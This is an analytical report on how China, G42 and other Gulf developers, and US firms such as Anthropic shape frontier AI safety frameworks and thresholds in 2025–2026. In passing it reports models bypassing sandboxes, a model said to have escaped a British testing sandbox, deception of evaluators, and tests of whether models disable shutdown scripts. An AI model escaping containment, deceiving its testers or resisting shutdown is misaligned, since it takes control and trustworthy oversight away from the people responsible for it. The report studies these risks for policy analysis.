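By mid-September 2026 China had begun drafting a mandatory national standard for AI agents, which would add the clearest obligation. Concordia AI's founder said it would be the first of its kind in the world. The standard might require tests of dangerous capabilities or cover only permissions, logs and human approval.

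An annex to version 3.0 suggests the second. According to a commentary in OhmyNews, it says each agent should receive its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a human should approve high-risk actions, and the operator should revoke the agent's credentials when retiring it. The commentary compares this to managing staff from hiring to departure. Such controls limit what an agent can do inside an organization that follows them, but they would not stop someone from downloading the underlying model and running it without them.

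No known Chinese rule imposes a binding duty tied to a model's dangerous capabilities, as SemiAnalysis also noted. The CAC had registered more than 700 generative AI models by the end of 2025, so the state could attach such a duty to a working registration system.

The Chinese government may not yet have the tests it would need to enforce a threshold for biological weapons. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, on gaps in routine testing. He wanted regular professional checks for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. A government still developing these ordinary tests would struggle to enforce such a threshold, whatever it thought of the idea.

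### China as an exporter of AI rules

China also wants other countries to adopt its approach. TC260 recommends coordinating national AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards through the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing proposed in 2025. The stated aim is a global governance framework with broad support.

Version 1.0 called for an international AI institution within the United Nations framework and for cooperation through APEC, the G20, BRICS and the Belt and Road partnerships. It also suggested studying an AI safety governance alliance that would give developing countries a greater voice. An organization of China's own design would give Beijing more control over the agenda than existing platforms do. The Foreign Ministry still supports the UN's leading role, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026),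 so the new body is meant to work alongside the UN.

The framework could be an attractive export. All three versions came with official English translations. A government with few AI specialists could adopt the list of risks and the five grades more easily than it could build its own system for testing frontier models. Li Yangchun, whose institute helped draft 3.0, emphasizes helping developing countries build AI capacity, in remarks carried by 央广网. Training and technology could make the rules more appealing. Chen and Gao found this combination of socialization and material incentives in China's promotion of internet norms.

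Some of the framework's content is aimed at smaller states. According to OhmyNews, the principles for trustworthy AI in version 3.0 include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. These two principles resemble norm subsidiarity because they would restrain powerful countries.

There are also reasons to doubt that export is the main purpose. Sheehan and Singer judged version 2.0 to be directed mainly at Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event a week before the UN General Assembly, and China used the UN meetings to present a different initiative, about spreading AI through other countries' economies. However, the release notice for 3.0, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), links the series to the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's 2023 diplomatic proposal.

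If they are right, strategic mimicry is a poor explanation for the framework, because a government that wanted only foreign approval would have little reason to turn the document into domestic standards within months. The proposal for a new organization does not show that any country has adopted China's rules, so whether China has successfully exported its AI safety norms remains unproven.

### Borrowed ideas or independent reasoning?

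Localization theory assumes that local actors began with a foreign norm, but Chinese officials could have reached similar conclusions independently by studying the same technology. For example, they could have recognized without reading an American policy document that a model with expert knowledge of chemistry might help a poisoner.

The framework shows some evidence of borrowing. Hong said that version 2.0 brought China further into line with international norms and responded to consensus concepts such as "trustworthy AI" (China Daily). Version 1.0 appeared a year after the first American framework, and its weapons clause has the same focus on people without expertise. These similarities show that the drafters knew the international debate, but not that it persuaded them.

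Recent events explain the newest material better, since they gave Chinese officials their own reasons to act. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real production systems. Version 3.0, released two weeks later, included cases of this kind. Researchers said that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had escaped a British government testing sandbox in August (as reported by The Standard). China's state security minister also warned that advanced American models could threaten the country's critical infrastructure.

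The Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of strategic deception in July 2025, two months before version 2.0 of the framework, but OhmyNews lists deception of evaluators among the elements that became prominent only in version 3.0. This suggests that incidents influenced the drafters more than the idea's availability in China did, although slow committee work could also explain the delay.

Independent reasoning explains the framework's list of dangers at least as well as localization does, but localization is more useful for explaining its response to them. The drafters kept the general method of identifying, grading and treating risks, and applied it through existing regulators, technical standards and industrial policy. They left out the American idea that a developer should publicly set its own limit and stop when it reaches it. These choices are largely what one would have predicted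 from the ranking of domestic norms.

Still, the same agencies might have designed the same response if no American framework had existed. If the drafters added or removed a danger after foreign developers had done so, without any new incident or technical finding, that would suggest borrowing rather than independent design. A mandatory agent standard that goes further than foreign rules would suggest that the drafters' reasoning no longer depends on a foreign model, whatever its origins.

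### Do the three powers mean the same thing by safety?

Ruiyi Guo and Bodong Zhang (2026) argue in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* that the EU, the United States and China use the same vocabulary to govern different things, which they call "structural incommensurability". They say the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimize, and China as infrastructure to keep stable. If they are right, China could not have localized an American safety norm in any simple sense, because the two countries never had the same thing in mind.

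Guo and Zhang tested the idea on official policy texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU AI Act, the 2023 US executive order on AI, and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Their software moved a window of 15 words or fixed phrases through each text and recorded which terms appeared together. They then built a network of terms for each jurisdiction and measured which terms had the most connections and which were connected to other influential terms.

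To find out what each text associates with safety, they used normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two terms appear together with how often they would by chance. Its standard formula is

NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −ln p(x, y),

where p is the share of windows that contain a term or a pair of terms. A score of 0 means that the terms meet as often as chance predicts, and 1 means that they always appear together.

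| | Term most closely associated with safety | NPMI | Windows with the term | Of these, windows that also contain "safety" or *anquan* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Health | 0.517 | 975 | 715 |
| United States | Robustness | 0.383 | 15 | 14 |
| China | Stability | 0.242 | 135 | 128 |

The American result is very weak. If the window moves forward one word at a time, a single mention of a word falls into 15 windows, so "robustness" and the second-ranked term, "reliability", each seem to occur about once in the whole American corpus. The finding that Americans understand safety as an engineering property may come from a single passage.

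The scores also show that the comparison used little text. "Safety" occurs in 280 American windows, and 280 × 15 / 14 = 300, so the NPMI of "robustness" is ln(N/300) / ln(N/14), where N is the total number of windows. Setting this equal to 0.383 gives an N of about 2,000. The same calculation gives about 7,400 windows for the EU and 6,200 for China. The Chinese finding has more support than the American one, since "stability" must occur at least nine times, but only the EU finding is based on many mentions.

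Guo and Zhang acknowledge other limits. Policy texts describe how governance should work, but enforcement may differ. The study covers only three jurisdictions, and its texts end in 2025, before version 3.0 and the agent policy. The choice of documents also affects the results, because a corpus with many rules on labelling AI content will make labelling look central to a country's idea of AI.

A deeper problem is that the words around a term show what a text emphasises more reliably than what the term means. A hospital and an airline would write about safety in different terms, but each could understand the other's accident report. Guo and Zhang agree that policymakers can understand one another's texts, but they locate the barrier in the procedures that follow. In China, the word *anquan* may lead to a filing or a grade, while in the EU "safety" leads to a conformity assessment.

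That narrower claim fits the evidence. An American developer that finds a dangerous capability consults its own threshold, while a Chinese company following TC260 would consider the application, its users and the regulator. But Guo and Zhang also argue that technical adjustment alone cannot bring the systems into line. Version 3.0 makes this hard to accept for at least some dangers. Testers in Shanghai, London and San Francisco can all check whether a model disables its shutdown script, even if their governments would respond differently to the result.

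## G42 and other Gulf developers

The Emirati technology group G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025. Unlike China's state framework, it adopts the idea that a developer should set its own limit and stop on reaching it. G42 trains language models for Arabic and Hindi, builds data centres, and supplies other companies' AI to governments and businesses. No law required it to publish a framework, but it depended on Washington for advanced chips, which gave it an obvious motive to do so besides believing in the idea.

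### Two thresholds and four levels of safeguards

A model crosses G42's biological threshold if it enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or if it helps design a new weapon that could do much more damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it automates powerful attacks in a way that could cause critical damage. METR, which reproduces long extracts from the framework, finds no other thresholds in it.

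In its launch announcement, G42 (2025) claimed that the thresholds also covered "autonomous decision-making risks", and The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) likewise listed autonomous operations. On its summary page, however, G42 describes autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as possible future additions.

The framework pairs its thresholds with two scales of safeguards. Deployment levels concern what users can get out of a released model, and security levels concern theft of the model's weights and sensitive data.

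| Level | Deployment safeguards | Security safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No new measures | No new measures, and open release is possible |
| 2 | Even a determined user cannot reliably obtain weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Criminals, terrorists or state-sponsored groups are highly unlikely to obtain the weights |
| 3 | Resist sophisticated attempts at misuse | Resist concerted, state-backed attempts to steal weights or key algorithmic secrets |
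| 4 | Resist concerted, state-backed attempts at misuse | Resist concerted, state-backed attempts to steal weights |

Levels 3 and 4 of G42's security scale set almost the same standard, so the top of the scale looks unfinished. G42 may not need those levels soon. If a model reaches one of the present thresholds, G42 will write a more advanced threshold that requires stronger safeguards, such as level 3. The present thresholds therefore seem to require only level 2.

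G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it cannot achieve the deployment level that the model needs, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot achieve the security level. The duty to pause is firmer, because G42 could satisfy the duty to restrict by selling a dangerous model to fewer customers.

Many G42 models may never reach the stage where these duties matter. G42 begins with preliminary tests on public and in-house benchmarks. If its model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that has been shown to be definitively below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is also below it. Suppose an outside model scores 60% on a virology benchmark, and a full evaluation has shown that it gives novices little help. A G42 model that scores 55% needs no further testing, while one that scores 65% may need in-depth tests.

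This rule spares a smaller developer some expensive trials, but it has no safety margin and is only as reliable as the benchmark and the other developer's evaluation. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers behind the frontier, is stricter. It exempts a model from the heavier measures only if the model scores substantially lower than both human experts and the frontier models of a fixed date (early 2024, in METR's example) and the developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

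For in-depth tests, G42 promises to use fine-tuning, careful prompting and software tools to bring out everything a model can do. It says it may also test models made for Arabic or Hindi in those languages, but does not commit to doing so. Such testing is the clearest local addition to the framework and a sensible one, since a model could refuse a dangerous request in English and answer it in Arabic.

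### The biological threshold and its American counterparts

The closest Western counterpart to G42's biological threshold is probably that of Magic, an American start-up that develops coding models. Both companies cover help for novices and help with new weapons in a single threshold, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI set a higher threshold for the most advanced weapons work.

| | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do | New or more advanced weapons |
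|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | A person with only introductory biology experience | Develop a biological weapon | Same threshold |
| Magic | A malicious non-expert | Synthesize an agent that could cause a pandemic | Same threshold |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Higher threshold |
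| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Higher threshold |

G42's threshold is stricter than Magic's because a weapon that could not cause a pandemic would still count. It is looser than Anthropic's because it covers only biological weapons, and because a model has to be more capable to guide someone with introductory biology than to guide a science graduate. G42's definition also lacks a baseline like OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, so after a bad test result the company could argue that the model had only repeated information already in textbooks.

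The similarities between G42 and the American companies are weak evidence about G42's motives, because the American companies resemble one another as much as G42 resembles them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that the published frameworks typically contain slight variations on one core threshold: whether a model significantly helps people with limited expertise to obtain, produce or use biological threats.

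### The governance board and its advisers

A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees the framework. Its four members are G42's chief responsible AI officer, head of responsible AI, head of technology risk and general counsel. They review the most capable models, investigate possible breaches and propose changes to the framework. G42's executive leadership committee must approve those changes.

All four are managers at the company they oversee. At the launch, Andrew Jackson headed the board and was also chief executive of Inception, the G42 subsidiary that develops its language models. He would therefore have helped decide whether his own unit's products were too dangerous to release. *G42 and Credo AI partner to embed 'Responsible AI' across Global South* (Essaid, 2026) gives his title as group chief AI officer, and it is unclear whether he still leads the board.

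G42 credits METR and SaferAI with helping to shape the framework's governance and risk mitigation. In doing so, METR did what norm entrepreneurs ordinarily do. The two organizations' help explains much of the framework's resemblance to American policies without assuming that G42 meant to deceive anyone. A developer that knew it had no experience writing frameworks would be expected to ask for this kind of help, but a developer that wanted a document to convince foreign readers would have gone to the same people.

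### G42's score in the SaferAI study

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. G42 came third with 24%, behind Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%), while Cohere came last with 8%.

Each criterion has a seven-step scale from 0% to 100%. A framework gets 10% for barely acknowledging a practice, 50% for addressing it moderately with important gaps, and 100% for exemplary treatment. Stelling and colleagues took the criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so a low score mostly measures how far a framework is from the practices of those industries.

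| Dimension | G42 | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 17% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 18% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Risk treatment | 24% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance | 38% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 24% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

G42 ranks as high as it does because of its governance score. The four dimensions count equally, and without governance its average would fall to about 20%, placing it fifth, behind OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. It received 90% for having a management risk committee, which no other company had in that form, and 90% for promising external audits. Both are organizational commitments that a company can make long before it has a dangerous model.

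The study discloses a conflict of interest. Its authors worked at SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework, and they derived the criteria from SaferAI's own model of risk management. This could have raised G42's score even if the scorers didn't favour it, because a company that took SaferAI's advice would naturally include more of what SaferAI looks for.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge three other limits. They scored documents rather than conduct, they checked whether commitments were present but not whether they were well designed, and reasonable people could disagree about individual scores. The missing check on quality can matter, as with G42's security levels, which earned 90%, the highest score for that criterion, although levels 3 and 4 are nearly identical. The study also gives G42's internal audits 25% in one passage and 10% in another.

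### G42's record since February 2025

G42 planned to introduce the framework in three phases. It gave itself six months to set up governance and basic security, and another six to expand safeguards and adversarial testing. Continuous improvement and outside collaboration would follow from February 2026. If the deadlines run from publication, readers can roughly check whether G42 kept its promises about audits and reports.

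| Promise | Frequency | Due by late 2026 | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report on capability tests, for the board and the leadership committee | At least every six months | 3 | None, though G42 may keep these private |
| Internal audit of compliance | Not specified | Unclear | None |
| External audit or review | Every year | 1 | None |
| Public transparency report | Every year | 1 | None |

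The missing transparency report is the most telling gap, because G42 meant to publish it. An auditor could have finished its work without outsiders hearing of it. In February 2026, when the first annual report was due, Essaid's list of G42's recent steps on responsible AI included the framework, the Seoul Commitments and a foundation set up with Microsoft, but no audit or report. But a short press list is weak evidence, and G42 may have published a report that attracted little notice.

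There is no known revision of the framework either. In May 2026, G42's website still offered it for download without mentioning a new version. G42 promised to update the text once a model reached a threshold. The lack of a known revision therefore suggests that G42 has not judged any of its models to have reached one, but it does not show how thoroughly G42 tested them.

Public test results are scarce. Alongside the framework, G42 launched the X-Risks Leaderboard, which measures AI models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Readers can use it to compare models, but they would also need to know which score G42 considers too high. In September 2025, G42 and Abu Dhabi's AI university released K2 Think, an open reasoning model. Its published safety results cover areas such as refusals and resistance to jailbreaks. These tests measure safeguards, which anyone who downloads the weights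 can try to remove, whereas the biological threshold concerns what the model could do without them.

G42's own thresholds matter less as it does more business with other companies' models. The National's *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI* (2026) reports that G42's subsidiary Inception42 will bring OpenAI's models to Abu Dhabi's national oil company and run them on infrastructure in the UAE. Inception42 and OpenAI also signed a five-year agreement to spread frontier AI through Emirati government, business and education. OpenAI decides whether those models are safe to release. G42's security standards could still matter a great deal if its data centres hold the weights, but its framework was written for its own models.

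G42 has also endorsed open models. In July 2026 it joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group led by Nvidia, and its chief executive called frontier open models "an essential part" of AI's future, according to The National's *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (2026). Open releases are compatible with the framework as long as the models stay at security level 1. From level 2 up, G42 has to keep the weights from malicious actors, which it cannot do after publishing them. An open release of a model near either threshold would be a good test of whether the framework governs G42's decisions.

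### Chips as a motive

G42's need for American chips began to shape its conduct more than a year before it published the framework.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August–October 2023 | Washington extends its licence requirements for advanced AI chips to Gulf countries |
| December 2023 | G42's chief executive says that the company is phasing out Chinese hardware |
| February 2024 | G42's investment arm says that it has sold its stakes in Chinese companies |
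| April 2024 | Microsoft announces a $1.5 billion investment in G42 |
| May 2024 | G42 signs the Seoul Commitments |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration announces limits on chip exports to most countries, including the UAE |
| 6 February 2025 | G42 publishes its framework |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration drops the planned limits, and the two governments announce a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi |
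| November 2025 | The US Commerce Department authorizes G42 and the Saudi company HUMAIN each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest |

The incentive explanation is that G42 adopted an American-style framework to look like a trustworthy destination for American technology. The order of events broadly supports this. G42 gave up Chinese suppliers before Microsoft invested, and it kept adding assurances while larger chip deals were still ahead.

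The framework appeared about three weeks after the Biden administration announced its chip limits, but this timing is weak evidence that the limits prompted it. It also appeared four days before the Paris summit, the deadline G42 had accepted in Seoul, which is enough to explain the date. Two outside organizations helped write the document, so work on it probably began before the January announcement.

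American demands focused on Chinese access to the technology. The Commerce Department made its November 2025 approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements. Microsoft's investment came with a binding agreement, involving both governments, that also included a general commitment to responsible AI development. No known licence or public part of that agreement required biological and cyber thresholds, a governance board or an annual transparency report. G42 appears to have adopted these voluntarily, although the unpublished terms may have required some of them.

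The two categories overlap in security. An American official who worries about China stealing a model would care about G42's security levels, and much less about whether a model helps a novice with biology. The security levels received one of the framework's highest marks in the SaferAI study. That is consistent with a document written partly for Washington, but G42 would have commercial reasons to protect its models and its customers' data regardless.

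### The Technology Innovation Institute

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the Abu Dhabi government research centre that develops the open Falcon models, also signed the Seoul Commitments but appears not to have published thresholds. Stelling and colleagues name it among six signatories that had failed to publish a framework.

TII could argue that it no longer builds frontier models. In Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026), Faisal Al Bannai, who heads the council that oversees TII, said the institute first competed at the frontier of large language models and then turned more towards smaller, specialized ones. Its Falcon-H1 models have between 500 million and 34 billion parameters, and some later experimental models have as few as 90 million.

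Being behind the frontier is a fair reason for TII not to run expensive tests, but a poor reason to publish nothing. G42 and Magic were also behind, and both promised fuller tests once their models passed a certain level. TII could have made a similar commitment in a few pages.

Al Bannai's own proposals differ from the American model. He argues that the organization that builds a model should not be the only one to declare it safe, and he wants independent reviews and common benchmarks. He also thinks the amount of scrutiny should depend on use, with more for a hospital system than for one that writes emails. TII is developing AgentGuard, a product with filters and "circuit breakers" meant to stop AI agents from doing things they should not. Al Bannai conceded that it would not cover every case.

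Some of this is more demanding than G42's framework, which leaves decisions to the company's own managers, but it includes no commitment to withhold anything. Al Bannai, who advises the UAE's president, has said that "nobody is going to slow down," so he is unlikely to press TII for a promise to stop.

### Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN and its data authority

Saudi Arabia launched HUMAIN, a state-owned AI company, in May 2025, after developers had signed the Seoul Commitments. Its purpose was to build data centres and models, and it immediately sought large numbers of American chips. It is not among the twelve companies on METR's December 2025 list, and no HUMAIN framework with capability thresholds has come to light since.

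The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), the government body responsible for data and AI policy, has published a different kind of guidance, which deals mainly with how people use AI, much as the Chinese grading scheme does. Its AI Ethics Principles of 2023 set out values such as fairness, privacy, reliability and accountability, and divide AI systems into four risk levels, from little or none to unacceptable. In 2024 it added guidelines on generative AI for government employees and the public. None of these documents is known to specify when a model is too capable to release.

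The Saudi government did not object to thresholds in principle. At Seoul, Saudi Arabia and the UAE were among the 27 countries that agreed to work on shared thresholds. The Saudi government therefore made a commitment that a Saudi developer did not, the reverse of what happened with China and Zhipu.

HUMAIN's case is harder to reconcile with the incentive explanation. It received the same chip authorization as G42, on the same day, apparently without publishing a framework. A company's incentive to write a framework depends on the additional reward for doing so, not the total value of the chips, and in November 2025 that reward seems to have been close to zero.

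G42 could not have known this in February 2025. It had drafted its framework under the Biden administration, which took a strong interest in AI safety. HUMAIN made its requests to the Trump administration, which was more interested in selling American technology. Both companies may have responded sensibly to what the US government wanted at the time. If so, the incentive explanation could still hold, but it is harder to test because the two companies differ in country, age and negotiating partner.

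### What the differences imply

| | G42 | TII | HUMAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home country | UAE | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
| Signed in Seoul | Yes | Yes | Founded later |
| Sought US chips on a large scale | Yes | Less clearly | Yes |
| Known help from METR or SaferAI | Yes | No | No |
| Public capability thresholds | Yes | None known | None known |

Emirati developers have not all internalized the norm, since TII made the same promise as G42 and did not keep it. G42 may have accepted the norm, but its commitment has not been tested. No public record shows a G42 model near a threshold, or a release that the company delayed to its own disadvantage. Its missing transparency report is only modest evidence against internalization, because a company that believes in a norm can still be slow with paperwork.

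Strategic mimicry fits the framework's unsupported claim about autonomy risks, its emphasis on governance, and the lack of public follow-up. It fits less well with the duty to pause development, which goes further than several American frameworks did, and with the decision to let METR and SaferAI examine the company's plans. It would also predict a framework from HUMAIN, unless HUMAIN had concluded that the US government no longer cared.

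Localization explains little of G42's text. The main candidates for local adaptation are the option of testing in Arabic and Hindi, and deployment level 2, which also covers misinformation, fraud and illicit images, though several Western companies worry about those too. G42's local priorities are easier to see in its products. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 unveils new operating model to deploy AI sovereignty* (2026) describes Digital Embassies, agreements that keep a country's data under its own laws even when the data centre is abroad, and Greenshield, a service that enforces such rules. Al Bannai's idea of sovereignty, that a country must be able to test and modify the AI it relies on, reflects the same priorities. But G42 has not rewritten its thresholds around these priorities.

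Commercial reputation explains more than any of the three accounts alone. G42 wants foreign governments to trust it with their data and American companies to trust it with their technology. Jackson told Essaid that when a company engineers trust into a system, adoption "happens faster at scale". G42's agreement with the American firm Credo AI covers governance tools and training for customers in poorer countries. G42 therefore has a commercial reason to have a safety framework even if no licence depends on it. Adopting one for that reason would be strategic mimicry if G42 ignored the framework's requirements, and an open exchange, like the UAE's renunciation of enrichment, if it followed them.

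The public evidence is not yet enough to decide between those two. It does not include the full terms of G42's agreement with Microsoft, the licence conditions, any audit, or a test result that G42 has compared with its own thresholds. TII and HUMAIN may also have internal policies that nobody outside has seen. An external audit of one named G42 model would be more informative than another framework from any of the three.

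## Responses to changes in US developers' commitments in 2026

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, so its changes of course in 2026 help show what adopters elsewhere had accepted. In February it dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower frontier development. An adopter that copied Anthropic only to win American approval would have had reason to follow it both times, first towards looser rules and then towards stricter ones.

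### The February revision

In its original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

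| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Safeguards for future models | Lists of required controls | A strong argument that the risk is contained, recommended to the whole industry |
| Plans for improvement | Part of the commitments | A published roadmap of goals that are not "hard commitments" |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

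Anthropic's new promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which it currently defines as those able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and will stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that they can all show that catastrophic risk is contained.

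Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor. Anthropic may then go ahead if it judges that the benefits justify the risks. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision if the case for it depends heavily on the risks other developers already pose. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, whatever others do.

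Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. No single company could implement some of the safeguards Anthropic had envisaged for later models. The research institute RAND had judged its own highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

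Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. As an invented example, suppose a careful developer's models have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's have an independent 6% chance, for a combined risk of about 7.9%. If the careful developer pauses, its 2% disappears, but the rival may take its customers and become more dangerous. The pause increases the overall risk only if the rival's risk rises above 7.9%. Anthropic gives no estimate of the effect and concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen".

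Defending the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee noted that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions specifically said that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The old pledge was therefore less binding than many readers assumed. The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July, so a foreign adopter trying to copy the original would have had trouble keeping up.

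### Contested norms and norm regress

Whether the February revision weakened the norm depends partly on what Anthropic was disputing. In *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020), the political scientists Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann argue that widespread disputes over a norm's validity weaken it, whereas disputes over its application can clarify and even strengthen it. In the 1990s, China denied that its missile sales broke its pledges, which was a dispute over application. If China had claimed a right to sell any missile to anyone, it would have been disputing the norm's validity.

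Anthropic mostly disputed how the safety norm applies, rather than whether it is valid. It still says that dangerous capabilities call for strong safeguards, but denies that a single developer must stop when others continue. Its decision to weigh risks against benefits comes closer to disputing the norm's validity, because preventing severe harm no longer automatically takes priority. A foreign reader could reasonably conclude that the company most associated with the pledge to pause no longer considered it workable.

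Ryder McKeown's *Norm Regress* (2009) describes how such a conclusion can spread. McKeown studied the US government's treatment of torture after the September 2001 attacks and proposed, in effect, a norm life cycle in reverse. Powerful "norm revisionists" openly challenge a rule that others had stopped questioning. If enough others follow, a cascade away from the norm begins, and the norm may eventually die.

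There are signs of norm regress among US developers. By July 2026, four of the five in the Future of Life Institute's index had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. But McKeown's model begins with an internalized norm, and the pledge to pause had never been internalized. The regress has also affected only part of the practice, since US states were making safety frameworks compulsory over the same period.

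A norm can also erode without anyone arguing against it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with the organizations behind the *Challenger* disaster, the Three Mile Island accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Before *Challenger*, engineers had repeatedly found damaged seals on the Space Shuttle's rocket boosters, but each safe flight made the damage seem more acceptable. Eventually, engineers who wanted to postpone a launch had to prove it was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe.

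Barkett and colleagues see the same commercial pressure and self-assessment in AI development. They chose their cases because investigators had documented them unusually well, so the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. Anthropic made its revision openly and published its reasons, so unnoticed drift is an unlikely explanation. But the revision has a similar effect on the burden of proof. Missing safeguards used to be enough to require a pause, whereas Anthropic now also needs evidence about its competitors before its promises to delay apply.

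### Amodei's call and Beijing's first replies

Amodei published his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed independent evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei wrote that AI systems improving their own successors "is starting to happen across the industry", which would leave testers less time between models.

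ETV Bharat reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that progress "should be slower", and that the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Amodei's call did not restore the February pledge, since Anthropic still had not promised to stop on its own. The two positions are consistent, because a company that thinks pausing alone is useless or harmful has good reason to ask for a joint pause.

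Chinese state media replied within two days. On 13 September, Global Times called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War playbook" meant to curb China's AI development and protect an American monopoly. On 14 September, China Daily called the appeals by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. It compared their plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The same day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance.

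Guo was milder on 15 September. He said AI was developing at an incredible speed and called for prompt safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control". He also said no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, which is close to Anthropic's argument in February. Beijing wants the United Nations to play the main role in solving this problem, whereas Amodei began with evaluators and coordination among companies.

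The newspapers mainly attacked China's exclusion from plans for a slowdown and the motives of the people proposing them. Global Times argued that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI, which assumes that the risk is real. Their criticism is closer to a dispute over how a norm applies than over whether it is valid, though neither category fully covers a complaint about who gets to write the rules.

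The third edition of the state's AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 14 September, during these exchanges. Its treatment of loss of control was probably not a response to Amodei, because the committee behind it had published an edition every September since 2024 and could hardly have written this one in the two days after his essay. On 1 September, before the essay appeared, the internet regulator had also warned about models that bypass sandboxes. The release shows that Chinese officials already had their own concern about the danger, but not that Amodei's call influenced them.

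### From the White House to Shenzhen

China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the United States had held a first dialogue on AI during recent trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the White House that day, President Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while President Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

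At the summit, the United States and China agreed on a continuing dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave November as the date of the next round. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

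Trump ruled out a slowdown as firmly as the Chinese newspapers had. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that unnamed others wanted to stop its progress because it was leading China by at least a year. Global Times had said that an American-led slowdown would keep China behind, so each side treated a slowdown as helping its rival.

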